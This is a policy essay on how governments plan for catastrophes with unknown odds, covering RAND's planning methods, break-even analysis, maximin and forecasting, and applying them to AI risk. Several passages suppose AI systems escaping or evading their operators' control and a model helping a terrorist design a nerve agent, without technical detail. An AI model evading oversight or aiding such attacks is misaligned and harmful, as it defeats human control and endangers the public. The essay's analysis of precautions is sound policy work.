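Britain's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, uses a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. Officials in the responsible department describe the worst version of the event they consider plausible, leaving out highly unlikely variations. With help from outside experts, they estimate how many people it would kill or injure, how much it would cost and which services it would disrupt. They also estimate the chance of a deliberate attack happening within two years, or an accident or natural hazard within five. These estimates place the risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. Emergency planners then use the scenario to work out how many hospital beds, generators or trained people they might need.

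An official scenario gives many organisations the same event to prepare for, which is useful for floods and power cuts. It is harder to use for events without reliable odds, because officials must know roughly how likely a version of the event is before they can leave it out. The omitted versions may also account for most of the expected harm. Suppose the official scenario has a one percent chance of happening and would kill 50,000 people, while an omitted version has a 0.01 percent chance and would kill 50 million. The expected toll is 500 deaths from the official scenario and 5,000 from the omitted one.

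The grid is also coarse at the extremes. In the 2023 edition, the lowest likelihood band covered everything below 0.2 percent, so a one-in-600 event and a one-in-a-million event would get the same likelihood score. The top impact band had no upper limit.

American planners have tried a more detailed version of the same idea. The Air Force wanted help with what its advisers called the "parade of terribles", the seemingly endless list of things that might go wrong. *Managing Risk in USAF Force Planning* (Camm, Caston and colleagues, RAND, 2009) sorts the list into seven kinds of threat, from natural disaster to a state's use of nuclear weapons, and adds a low-risk future. Its scorecard has a row for each future and a column for each policy, and each cell holds a subjective probability and a damage score from 1 to 20.

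In the scorecard's purely illustrative figures, a major insurgency has a 45 percent chance and a damage score of 3 under current policy, while a nuclear threat or attack has a 7 percent chance and a score of 20. Multiplying these gives 1.35 for the insurgency and 1.4 for the nuclear case, so the two are about equally important even though the insurgency is more than six times as likely. The scorecard can also show how a policy changes both the odds and the damage. For example, helping partner countries fight irregular wars lowers the insurgency's probability to 30 percent and its damage score to 1.

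To fill in each cell, planners study who has an interest in the dispute, what an opponent ("Red") might do, and what the United States ("Blue") could do about it. They then follow the possible moves through a simple decision tree. This works for a confrontation over Taiwan, one of the cases that Camm and colleagues examine. It is much less suitable for a loss of control over AI, where there may be no opponent. Camm and colleagues describe the numbers as a record of what senior leaders believe. Writing those beliefs as numbers makes disagreements easier to see, but people who were not part of the discussion can easily mistake "7 percent" for a measurement.

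### Assumption-based planning

Assumption-based planning starts with a plan that already exists, and planners can use it without estimating any probabilities. James Dewar and others at RAND developed it in work for the US Army's senior leaders. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, uses it to compare several possible plans side by side. Planners take these steps:

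1. List the assumptions behind the plan, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the "load-bearing" assumptions, whose failure would make the plan a bad choice, and judge which of them could plausibly fail.
3. Choose signposts, which are observable signs that an assumption is failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Prepare hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails anyway.

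The June 2026 executive order's arrangements for frontier models, for example, depend on the assumption that leading developers will take part voluntarily. An obvious signpost that this assumption is failing would be a major release that the developer never offered for testing. Officials could shape events by giving participating companies early warning of software flaws, and could hedge by drafting a bill to make access compulsory. The order also rests on a less obvious assumption, that the models most in need of attention will be good at breaking into computers. A signpost for that assumption is harder to find because the order's threshold measures only this ability.

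This kind of planning mainly produces a list of signposts and a set of prepared responses. Their quality depends on how well critics examine the plan, and Davis wants those critics to be fierce. But even fierce critics can miss an assumption that everyone shares. A signpost helps only if it appears before the disaster and someone has the authority to act on it.

Davis describes a related method that RAND developed as the Cold War ended. Planners sketch a future without surprises, list the known points where events could go one way or another, and then draw up a long list of shocks. They write fairly detailed plans for the known points but cannot do so for every shock. Each shock is improbable, yet the chance that at least one will happen can be high. If planners list 20 independent shocks and each has a five percent chance of happening within a decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20,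 or about 64 percent. This is a good argument for hedges, such as reserve forces and research, that would be useful in many crises.

### Capabilities-based planning

The Defense Department adopted capabilities-based planning in 2001. Under this approach, planners decide what the armed forces should be able to do across a wide range of circumstances, instead of designing them for one expected war. They then choose a mix of capabilities to suit those circumstances within a limited budget.

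In an example Davis gives from the 1990s, analysts charted how American forces would fare as warning time and enemy strength varied. The forces did well in the standard case, which assumed several days of warning, but would probably fail if war came suddenly. Adding a fairly small force with precision weapons that could arrive quickly made success possible in many more cases, at least with helpful allies. Analysts who looked only at the standard case would have seen little reason to buy that force.

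Officials who disagree about the future can also see where their disagreement affects a purchase. In another of Davis's examples, the most expensive option is a good buy under one set of strategic beliefs and a waste of money under another. Averaging the two views would hide this, while showing both results lets a minister see that the argument is about strategy and that a more precise cost estimate would not settle it.

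Capabilities-based planning needs a fixed budget. Davis warns that without a limit on spending, it can become a search for shortfalls followed by a request for unlimited money. In its early years, some Pentagon planners refused to discuss particular adversaries and often failed to make the choices needed to stay within the budget. Planners need some idea of the events they are preparing for, or they cannot tell whether a capability would be useful. An agency could justify almost any amount of computing power as preparation for AI catastrophe if nobody asked how the agency would use it.

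### Designing for the failure of prediction

Most planners respond to a failed forecast by trying to improve the next one. Danzig thinks they should also expect the next one to fail and buy equipment accordingly. He cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who put more than 27,000 questions about political and economic events to 284 experts and found few signs that expertise improved their forecasts. Danzig also notes that Pentagon planners in 1990 did not foresee the break-up of the Soviet Union, the rapid rise of China, the attacks of September 2001 or the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

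Failed forecasts do little to reduce demand for new ones. Danzig observes that a national security adviser who learns that a country may build a nuclear weapon will next want to know when, how many, and on what kind of missile. Officials who admit they cannot answer may lose money and influence to others who sound more certain. When Danzig was writing, the law also required the Defense Department to produce a 20-year forecast every four years.

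One of Danzig's five recommendations is to make decisions faster, while leaving some details of a programme open until planners know more. From 2005 to 2008, roadside bombs and similar devices caused between 50 and 80 percent of American deaths in Iraq. All the main types had appeared by 2004 or 2005, but the Pentagon did not act on requests for better-protected vehicles until late 2007. It delayed partly because military leaders hoped such campaigns would be short and did not want equipment with few other uses. Danzig wants a separate, faster purchasing system that the Secretary of Defense can use for urgent and unexpected needs.

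He also recommends production that can switch between products. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had demonstrated a process that could make a million units of vaccine against a previously unknown virus within 16 weeks. The agency prepared a general process and planned to add the details once the virus appeared, so it did not have to predict the virus.

Equipment should be easy to adapt. Danzig contrasts the F-22 fighter, built for a narrow mission, with the B-52 bomber, "essentially a flying box" that has carried weapons its designers could not have imagined. He recommends building more things to last only a few years, so that the armed forces can replace them when conditions change. He also wants the services and allies to keep trying different designs, even if this means some duplication. When the United States lacked minesweepers for the Strait of Hormuz, Italy had them because it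 had made different investments.

Danzig's advice on biological attack is especially relevant to AI. Government sensors looked for a fixed list of germs, but an attacker could alter a germ or create a new one. Danzig suggests regularly testing the blood of police officers and firefighters at the end of their shifts to find clusters of infection. Any germ an attacker chooses must still make people ill, so officials do not need to guess which one it will be. The cyber benchmark in the 2026 executive order is more like the list of known germs. Monitoring for damage or unexplained activity, whatever capability caused it, would be closer to the blood tests.

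CNAS (2017) places Danzig's advice within a wider move away from explicit prediction and towards agility, along with General Stanley McChrystal's argument that organisations should worry less about efficiency and more about responding quickly. But an agile organisation still responds after the surprise, which may be too late if the first event is catastrophic. A response time of sixteen weeks, which is very fast for a vaccine, would be much too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

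Danzig recognises some limits to this approach. He still wants better foresight, and he notes that a country cannot buy a hundred armies and let most fail, as an investor can with shares. The Pentagon also had no good way to value flexibility. Danzig mentions proposals to price it like a stock option, but thinks the science needs more work. Until then, a planner can say that adaptable equipment is worth paying extra for, but has trouble saying how much.

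### Robust decision making

RAND researchers developed robust decision making to compare policies when people cannot agree on the odds. A robust policy performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, though it may not be the best policy in any of them. Analysts usually try to agree on assumptions first and then find the best policy. In robust decision making, they look for a decision that people can agree on even while they dispute the assumptions.

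Popper describes the process. Officials and analysts begin by sorting everything that matters into four groups:

- **policies**, the actions that the decision-makers could take;
- **futures**, made from uncertain factors that the decision-makers do not control;
- **models**, which are competing accounts of how actions and outside events cause results;
- **measures**, the outcomes people care about and the levels they would accept.

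The sorting already makes officials think about who can take which actions. For example, a company decides whether to release a new AI model, so the NSA has to treat the release as an uncertainty. People with the same evidence may also use different models of cause and effect. Popper gives the example of John Bolton and Samantha Power, both former American ambassadors to the United Nations, who could read the same file and draw opposite conclusions. The camps in the AI debate differ in a similar way, and robust decision making lets analysts run the calculation with each camp's model.

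A computer then tests each policy in hundreds, thousands or even millions of futures. Analysts usually spread these futures evenly over the range of possibilities instead of choosing them according to how likely they are, so failing in many of them doesn't mean a policy will probably fail.

Planners next search for the conditions under which a policy fails. In a water supply study described by Davis, analysts found that 75 percent of the futures in which the existing strategy did poorly fell into two groups. In one, the population grew quickly and people voluntarily saved little water, so supplies ran short. In the other, growth was slow and people saved water anyway, so the strategy was needlessly expensive. The analysts found these scenarios by looking for what the failures had in common, rather than choosing them at the start.

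Officials can then revise the policy to deal with its weaknesses and test it again. It often helps to make the policy adaptive by agreeing in advance on signs that will trigger a change. In its work on climate change, RAND compared a crash programme to cut pollution with one that started just as fast but relaxed its deadlines if costs rose too high. The crash programme was worth its cost in only a small share of the futures considered, while the flexible version gave acceptable results in almost all of them.

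Finally, analysts compare the remaining policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. They bring in probabilities only at this stage. They show how the ranking changes as the odds of a bad future rise, and leave officials to decide which odds are credible.

The method depends on the quality of its models, and no model of an AI system escaping control has a track record that analysts could check. Popper suggests that where no formal model exists, as in much of diplomacy, experts can write down their beliefs about cause and effect so that others can test the consequences. He answers the objection that such models would be arbitrary by noting that officials already rely on them but keep them in their heads. This is a reasonable defence of writing the models down, but they may still be inaccurate. Analysts must also judge which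 futures are plausible, and anyone who excludes a future as too far-fetched has estimated its probability. A policy with no regret can still have a terrible result if every available alternative is at least as bad.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must choose whether to wait, build test capacity and countermeasures, or require official approval before any frontier AI release. The table gives an invented loss for each policy in three possible futures, in arbitrary units that combine money, delayed benefits and harm to people. In the benign future, AI causes no catastrophe under any policy.

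| Policy | Benign future | Misuse future | Loss-of-control future | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Build test capacity and countermeasures | 10 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 25 |
| Require approval | 40 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

An official who trusts the odds can calculate the expected cost of each option. If the benign future has a probability of 98 percent and each of the other two has one percent, waiting has an expected cost of 0.98 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 100 = 2. The expected cost is 10.8 for test capacity and 40 for mandatory approval, so the official should wait.

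Someone who cares only about the worst possible result will ignore those odds and compare the largest possible losses. These are 100 for waiting, 70 for test capacity and 45 for approval, so this person should require approval.

A policy's regret in each future is its cost minus the lowest cost in that column. The lowest costs are 0 in the benign future, 30 in the misuse future and 45 in the loss-of-control future. Waiting therefore has regrets of 0, 70 and 55, test capacity has 10, 0 and 25, and approval has 40, 5 and 0. A planner who wants the smallest maximum regret would build test capacity, since its highest regret is 25. Planners can now justify any of the three policies from the same table without an arithmetic error, depending on which decision rule they use.

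The calculation becomes more useful when officials vary the odds. Suppose misuse is the only danger and has probability p. Waiting has an expected cost of 100p. Test capacity has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) + 30p, which simplifies to 10 + 20p. Test capacity therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above 12.5 percent. To choose between the two, officials only have to agree on whether the probability of misuse is above or below one in eight, rather than on its exact value.

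Now suppose that misuse and loss of control are equally likely and have a combined probability q. Waiting costs 100q, test capacity costs 10 + 40q, and approval costs 40 whatever q is. Test capacity has the lowest expected cost when q is between about 17 and 75 percent, so people who disagree widely about the danger could support the same policy. However, an official who is 98 percent sure of a benign future still has good reason to wait.

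An adaptive policy can improve on all three. The government could build the capacity to test models now and agree to require approval if tests show that models are evading their operators' control. If this lowers the cost in the loss-of-control future from 70 to 50, the policy's highest regret falls from 25 to 10. But if officials miss the warning in the tests, the cost stays at 70, and a false alarm in the benign future would delay the industry unnecessarily.

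Regret also has an odd weakness, in that adding a bad option can change how it ranks the others. For example, a complete ban on frontier development might have costs of 100, 90 and 20 in the three futures. None of the three rules would select the ban, but adding it to the original three policies reduces the lowest cost in the loss-of-control future from 45 to 20. This raises the highest regret of test capacity from 25 to 50, while that of approval stays at 40, so approval becomes the preferred policy. An official who drew up the list of options could therefore influence the result without changing any cost or probability.

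The result also depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If every cost in the loss-of-control future were 100 times larger, approval would have the smallest maximum regret. With those larger costs and the original odds of 98, 1 and 1 percent, test capacity would replace waiting as the option with the lowest expected cost, narrowly ahead of approval. Researchers disagree about how much weight such huge, improbable losses should have in policy, and about whether anyone can sensibly choose without probabilities. The table also omits the possibility that a policy changes the odds, which Camm and colleagues include. Mandatory approval might make a loss of control less likely, or it might drive developers to a country with weaker rules.

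### How far the agencies use these methods

RAND's reviews show that security agencies have adopted parts of these methods but not a complete system. Davis credits RAND's ideas with influencing the Pentagon's 1997 strategy review, and says that capabilities-based planning and balancing a portfolio of investments were accepted practice by 2012. The Pentagon's most recent strategy review at that time had also used a small set of test scenarios. At Congress's request, RAND had written a plan for withdrawing forces from Iraq that specified how to adapt if things went wrong.

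Some of the clearest successes were in logistics, where the Army got much better at having spare parts available when units needed them. Davis attributes much of this to plentiful, up-to-date figures on demand, and says recent logistics work had more to do with using rich data well than with deep uncertainty. These successes are therefore weak evidence of how the Army would handle an event with no past cases.

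A decade later Popper found no complete structure for robust decision making anywhere in the existing American national security system, by which he means the diplomats, military planners and intelligence agencies together. He describes six obstacles:

- **Short and long term.** Officials often plan an operation separately from its political consequences. In Iraq the United States won the battle easily but had given too little thought to what would follow.
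- **Lost doubts.** Junior analysts know how weak their sources are, but summaries lose those doubts on the way up, and leaders see a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports.
- **Separate agencies.** Each organisation keeps its own information and responsibilities, although a complex problem rarely falls within one organisation's expertise.
- **Groupthink.** A team under pressure finds encouraging evidence for its plan and resents people who raise doubts late. The most articulate or most often repeated view can also crowd out the rest.
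- **Frozen scenarios.** The armed services negotiate an official set of scenarios at great expense. Nobody then wants to reopen it, because a new scenario might threaten one service's programmes.
- **Weak foresight offices.** Leaders create these offices with fanfare, then neglect or close them because busy colleagues see no benefit. The survivors are those whose work other departments want.

Davis had already seen similar problems at the Pentagon, which makes many decisions by consensus among people whose job is to protect their own offices' programmes. Established analysis teams may be attached to large computer models and standard scenarios that cannot be used to answer a new question quickly. Successful leaders like to deal with the most important thing first, which can leave no money for hedges against several less likely dangers. Davis also blames the separation between the people who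 decide what equipment the forces need and the people who buy it.

Intelligence agencies have a further difficulty, because officials expect them to say what will happen. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* argues that methods meant to eliminate uncertainty can make intelligence estimates less accurate, less clear and less useful, and that analysts would do better to assess the uncertainty. Popper would instead have analysts study which future events would prevent a policy from reaching its goals, how easily the policy would fail, and how officials might change it. He thinks agencies could do this with the staff and models they already have. But it would bring analysts closer to policymakers, and the usual separation exists partly to stop policymakers from influencing the intelligence.

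For crises, Davis recommends giving leaders at least two explanations of what an adversary is doing, along with a best case, a bad case and the most likely case. By that advice, Jen Easterly's proposed AI council should write down both the most plausible harmless explanation for an incident and the most dangerous one, and prepare in case its preferred explanation is wrong.

Davis and Popper have reasons both to praise the methods and to stress how much work remains, because RAND helped to invent the methods and the Pentagon funded both reviews. Neither review counts how many offices use each method, and some offices may use them skilfully even though Popper found that no complete system exists. There is still some reason to trust the reviews, since Davis and Popper know the Pentagon's planning from the inside and criticise an important client.

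Their account weakens the claim that security agencies have a special skill at planning for AI catastrophe. The agencies have a lot of experience with exercises, opposing teams and expensive reserves, but the two most detailed demonstrations of robust decision making in these reviews concern water and climate, both civilian subjects. The methods are public, and a civilian AI agency could hire RAND as easily as the Air Force can. It would face many of the same obstacles, especially if it had to work with several other departments. But a new agency would have no old weapons programmes to protect when it chose its scenarios.

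## How much weight an improbable catastrophe should get

Officials who have no reliable odds for a catastrophe still have to decide how much weight to give it against other uses of their money. An economist would normally multiply the loss by its probability. Some security officials have preferred to act on the worst possible outcome. The choice between these rules can determine which policy officials choose, as the invented cost table showed.

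### Break-even analysis

Even when nobody can estimate a catastrophe's probability, officials can calculate how high it would have to be to justify the cost of a precaution. Suppose a measure costs C a year and reduces the yearly probability p of an event by a fraction r. If the event would cause a loss L, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × r × L each year, which exceeds its cost when p is greater than C/(rL).

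A programme that costs $1 billion a year and cuts the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 10 percent breaks even if the chance of the catastrophe would otherwise be 0.1 percent a year ($1 billion/(0.1 × $10 trillion)).

The answer depends heavily on r. If the same programme removes only one percent of the risk, the break-even probability rises to one percent a year. Engineers can estimate r for a sea wall from past floods, but nobody has similar evidence for AI model testing. People who seem to disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe may instead disagree about whether the precaution would work. C also exceeds the agency's budget if the measure delays useful products.

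Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) when the method gives an answer. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it, even if they cannot say where in that range the benefits will fall. He calls this bounded uncertainty. But if a technology's costs could be anything from nothing to human extinction, and its benefits anything from nothing to trillions of dollars, officials cannot decide by comparing the ranges.

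The White House budget office strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values. But it treats them as only one source of help, according to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a law-review reply to Sunstein's earlier work. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) found the office's 2003 guidance on uncertain catastrophes vague, but also that decision science has no agreed method to replace it.

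### The one percent doctrine

In a 2006 book, the journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney the much simpler rule that the government must treat a threat as a certainty if there is a one percent chance that it is real. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) connect this "one percent doctrine" with the American government's hypervigilance about Iraq's weapons programmes, which they call a tragic example of worst-case thinking taken to its limit.

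Under the doctrine, officials treat a one percent threat as certain, which multiplies its weight by 100. A one percent chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $10 billion, but an official who treats the loss as certain could justify spending almost $1 trillion to prevent it. A government that faced ten such threats could not afford to spend that much on each.

Designing Decisions' online essay *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World* partly defends the doctrine. It argues that policymakers in 2001 could not say whether the chance they were discussing was 50 percent, 10 percent, one percent or lower without pretending to know more than they did. That is a good reason to distrust a precise calculation, but it also undermines the doctrine, because officials who cannot estimate a probability do not know whether it has reached one percent.

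The doctrine also leaves out the dangers of the response. Maximin, decision theorists' name for the worst-case rule applied to the cost table, requires comparing the worst outcomes of every option. Before the invasion of Iraq, a planner using maximin would have had to consider the worst result of a war as well as the worst result of leaving Saddam Hussein in power. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote in their 2011 study of homeland security, gives a civilian example. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but without it a country might run short of power and fall into anarchy. Anyone who considers only one of these outcomes can justify whichever policy they already prefer.

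### When the worst case should decide

Maximin has serious defenders. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein examines, imagines a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second gamble, because an extra $50 is not worth an unknown chance of being shot. Gardiner borrows from John Rawls the conditions under which this is sensible:

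- nobody can assign reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about the gains the safe option gives up;
- the other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing a danger as unrealistic already requires some judgement of its probability.

The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy in practice. If people could remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, they should pay, but governments rarely face such easy choices. Sunstein thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He cites nuclear power and genetically modified crops as a warning, because earlier writers used both as model cases for precaution and those examples now look badly out of date.

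Economists have objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this as a general objection because it assumes that the chooser has probabilities to work with. Milton Friedman denied that uncertainty differs from risk, since people's choices can always be read as if they had assigned odds to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, though those probabilities would not show how dangerous the cars are. He accepts, however, that complete ignorance of the odds is rare in regulation and that officials can often give at least a range.

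His strongest objection to following maximin everywhere is that a society's budget is limited. He imagines a society facing perhaps 20 catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser disasters, some of them 90 percent likely. Each would be expensive to prevent. If the society spends its budget on preventing the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left to prevent a disaster that is very likely to happen.

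Sunstein thinks the worst case should decide a choice when it is much worse under one option than under the other, neither option has hugely greater gains, and the safe choice does not involve extremely heavy losses. His earlier article *Maximin* calls deciding by the worst case generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. But he also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe with unknown odds if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

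By these tests, the worst case is a good argument for testing models, guarding them against theft and preparing to contain an escaped system, since a country gives up little by doing so. It is a much weaker argument for a ban on frontier development, which might deprive patients of new treatments. Its strength as an argument for a licensing system is somewhere in between, depending mainly on how long licensing delays useful models.

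### Homeland security after 2001

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied break-even analysis to the rise in American spending after the attacks of September 2001. They calculated that by 2009 federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security and related intelligence than before the attacks. To favour the spending, they assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new money removed another 45 percent of the original risk.

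The table shows how often attacks of various sizes would have to happen without the new spending for it to break even.

| Loss from one attack | Example | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Car bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | Attacks of September 2001 | About one a year |
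| $1 trillion | Nuclear attack on a port | One every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | One every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart concluded that the extra spending as a whole failed the test, in most cases "spectacularly so", although particular measures might pass. They left out another $10 billion a year of private spending, the time passengers lost at airports, and an estimated 500 extra road deaths a year among people who drove short distances to avoid the queues.

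One objection is that attacks were rare because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that the new measures would have to prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year to justify the effort by ordinary standards of acceptable risk. Even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded, they say, the toll would have been much lower. A list of exposed plots leaves out people who gave up before forming one, and Mueller and Stewart do not claim to know how many there were.

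Their method also tests one size of attack at a time, although the same spending might prevent attacks of several sizes. A $5 trillion attack every 60 years and a $1 trillion attack every 12 years would together be enough to break even. Counting both lowers the rate required for each, but these rates are still far above anything in the historical record. For people who fear a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, Mueller and Stewart recommend spending specifically against nuclear terrorism.

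Their answer to the objection that the future may be worse than the past is less useful for AI. They say that people who expect terrorists to become much more destructive should explain why, and point out that the 2001 attacks, the Oklahoma City bombing and the Tokyo gas attack did not start the waves of mass killing that experts predicted. Decades of records on terrorism support this reply. Highly capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, and their abilities are still growing quickly, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the systems of 2030.

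When Mueller and Stewart examined how the Department of Homeland Security handled probability, they also found only one published numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. The department described the likelihood of attack with words such as "high", "imminent" and "persistent". It frequently scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to up to 20 for likelihood. A target that nobody was expected to attack could therefore score 80 and outrank one with 50 points for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood. Multiplying the two scores would have given the first target a zero.

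The National Research Council reached a similar judgement in 2010, after a review that took almost two years. It had low confidence in most of the department's risk analyses, except those of natural disasters. The department seems to have analysed risk adequately only where it had long records, and an AI catastrophe is much more like the risks without them. By contrast, Mueller and Stewart say that several civilian bodies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, routinely use cost-benefit and risk methods. All this evidence is at least fifteen years old and concerns one department, so it is a weak guide to the NSA.

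The incentives have probably changed less than the methods. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who observed that politicians who support more security spending can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, they can say the measures worked, and if one does come, they can say the country needs more of them. An agency responsible for catastrophic AI risks would have the same excuse. However, the AI industry has much more money and influence than people who object to airport queues, so it is better able to resist precautions, whether excessive or necessary.

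### Probability or possibility

Michael Fitzsimmons defended the use of probabilities in defence planning in *The Problem of Uncertainty in Strategic Planning* (2006). Montgomery and Nelson examine the alternative, which the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking. Planners who use it focus on how bad an event would be instead of how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson think both approaches are useful but go wrong in predictable ways.

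Planners who rely on probabilities tend to treat small ones as zero. Before September 2001, the FBI and the aviation authorities did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they considered this highly unlikely. Analysts can also attach numbers to guesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, once gave a 90 percent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He later called the estimate "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

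Planners who disregard probabilities may base their decisions on the most frightening story. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for such an attack encouraged leaders to keep missiles ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely. President Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible plot.

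Extra detail makes a story feel more probable, even though each added condition makes it less probable. If a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, there is about a 3 percent chance that all five will happen. A reader who finds each step believable may still conclude that the catastrophe is likely.

Scenarios can reveal gaps in preparation even if nobody knows their odds. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal officials would disagree about what to do. These findings would also have been useful in a natural epidemic.

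To keep scenarios under control, Montgomery and Nelson advise planners to change as little about the world as possible. In particular, they warn against assuming machine-learning methods that do not yet exist. This has turned out to be poor advice for AI, because a planner who followed it in 2020 would probably have rejected a scenario like the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

Defenders of planning under deep uncertainty reply that an unfounded estimate can mislead as badly as a vivid story. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who noted that a political scientist could be made to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on that estimate. The National Research Council likewise criticised Homeland Security for "trusting numbers that are highly uncertain".

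RAND's Jason Matheny has worked on both sides of this dispute. In an interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), he recommends measures that would help under many assumptions, such as better safety testing and laboratory security. He would also be careful about publishing a model's code, because nobody can take it back after finding a problem. These measures make sense even without precise odds, but a government deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on AI or on vaccines still needs at least rough odds.

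### What forecasters can measure

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, tried to get better probability estimates by running a forecasting tournament on world events, in which tens of thousands of people made millions of judgements. Matheny, who helped to organise it, told Schneider and Hauser that the simple average of a large crowd did better than a group of selected experts deliberating together. Giving more weight to people with good forecasting records improved the results a little. He concludes that the usual credentials are an unreliable guide to who has expertise, not that expertise is useless.

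A security agency could use this method for questions such as whether a certain country will steal a frontier model within a year. The method is far less informative about very small probabilities because of how forecasters are scored. A common score, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

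Suppose many events each have a true probability of one percent. A forecaster who always says one percent will have an average score of 0.0099 in the long run. A second forecaster who always says 0.1 percent, ten times too low, will score about 0.00998, less than one percent worse. With 100 such events, there is a 37 percent chance that none will happen, and the second forecaster would then have the better score. A tournament that can identify people with good judgement about ordinary politics cannot check their estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

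Intelligence analysts' vocabulary has a similar limit. The American agencies' 2015 standard for analytic writing matches phrases to ranges of probability. Its lowest range, "almost no chance" or "remote", runs from one to five percent. The $1 billion programme described earlier broke even at 0.1 percent a year, so an official deciding whether to fund it would need to distinguish between probabilities below one percent, which the scale does not cover.

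For AI, the estimates are opinions, and they vary widely. Matheny was struck in 2023 by how many leading researchers signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction, but he expected much more disagreement about when and how it might happen. The security practitioners surveyed in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050 at anywhere from about one percent to 10 percent or more.

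Even estimates this far apart can support some decisions. The table shows how likely a catastrophe before 2050 would have to be for several hypothetical measures to break even. It assumes a loss of $100 trillion, as in the liability example, and the same risk each year.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even chance before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percent | 0.24 percent |
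| $1 billion | 1 percent | 2.4 percent |
| $100 billion | 50 percent | 4.7 percent |
| $100 billion | 10 percent | 21 percent |

People who put the danger at one percent and people who put it at 10 percent should both support the $1 billion programme if it removes a tenth of the risk, but only the second group should if it removes a hundredth. A $100 billion restriction needs either a very pessimistic forecast or good evidence that it would work to justify it. Evidence about whether a precaution works may therefore be more useful than another survey about the odds of catastrophe. It is also easier to collect, because researchers can test whether a safeguard stops an AI agent without waiting for a catastrophe.

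### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine vivid scenarios with numbers. It argues that analysts lack probabilities for AI catastrophes and, more fundamentally, have not even imagined many of them. Its model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. One team would keep writing detailed stories to move events out of the last group, and insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing unusual risks, would estimate how likely and how costly the events in each story would be. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the story, and begin again.

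Carpenter and colleagues borrow the idea from an exercise that American insurers carry out under the federal terrorism insurance programme. In one case, insurers had to imagine a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, and were given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Carpenter and colleagues write a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses a model to design a cheap nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars.

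Writing scenarios can help analysts notice dangers they would otherwise miss. Suppose a disaster has a one percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, for an expected cost of $10 billion a year. If analysts who never write scenarios notice only 30 percent of such dangers, they will underestimate the expected cost by an average of $7 billion a year per danger. A detailed scenario can also show where someone could have intervened. In the subway case, the model's developer might have noticed the request for poisons, or a laboratory might have noticed a missing chemical.

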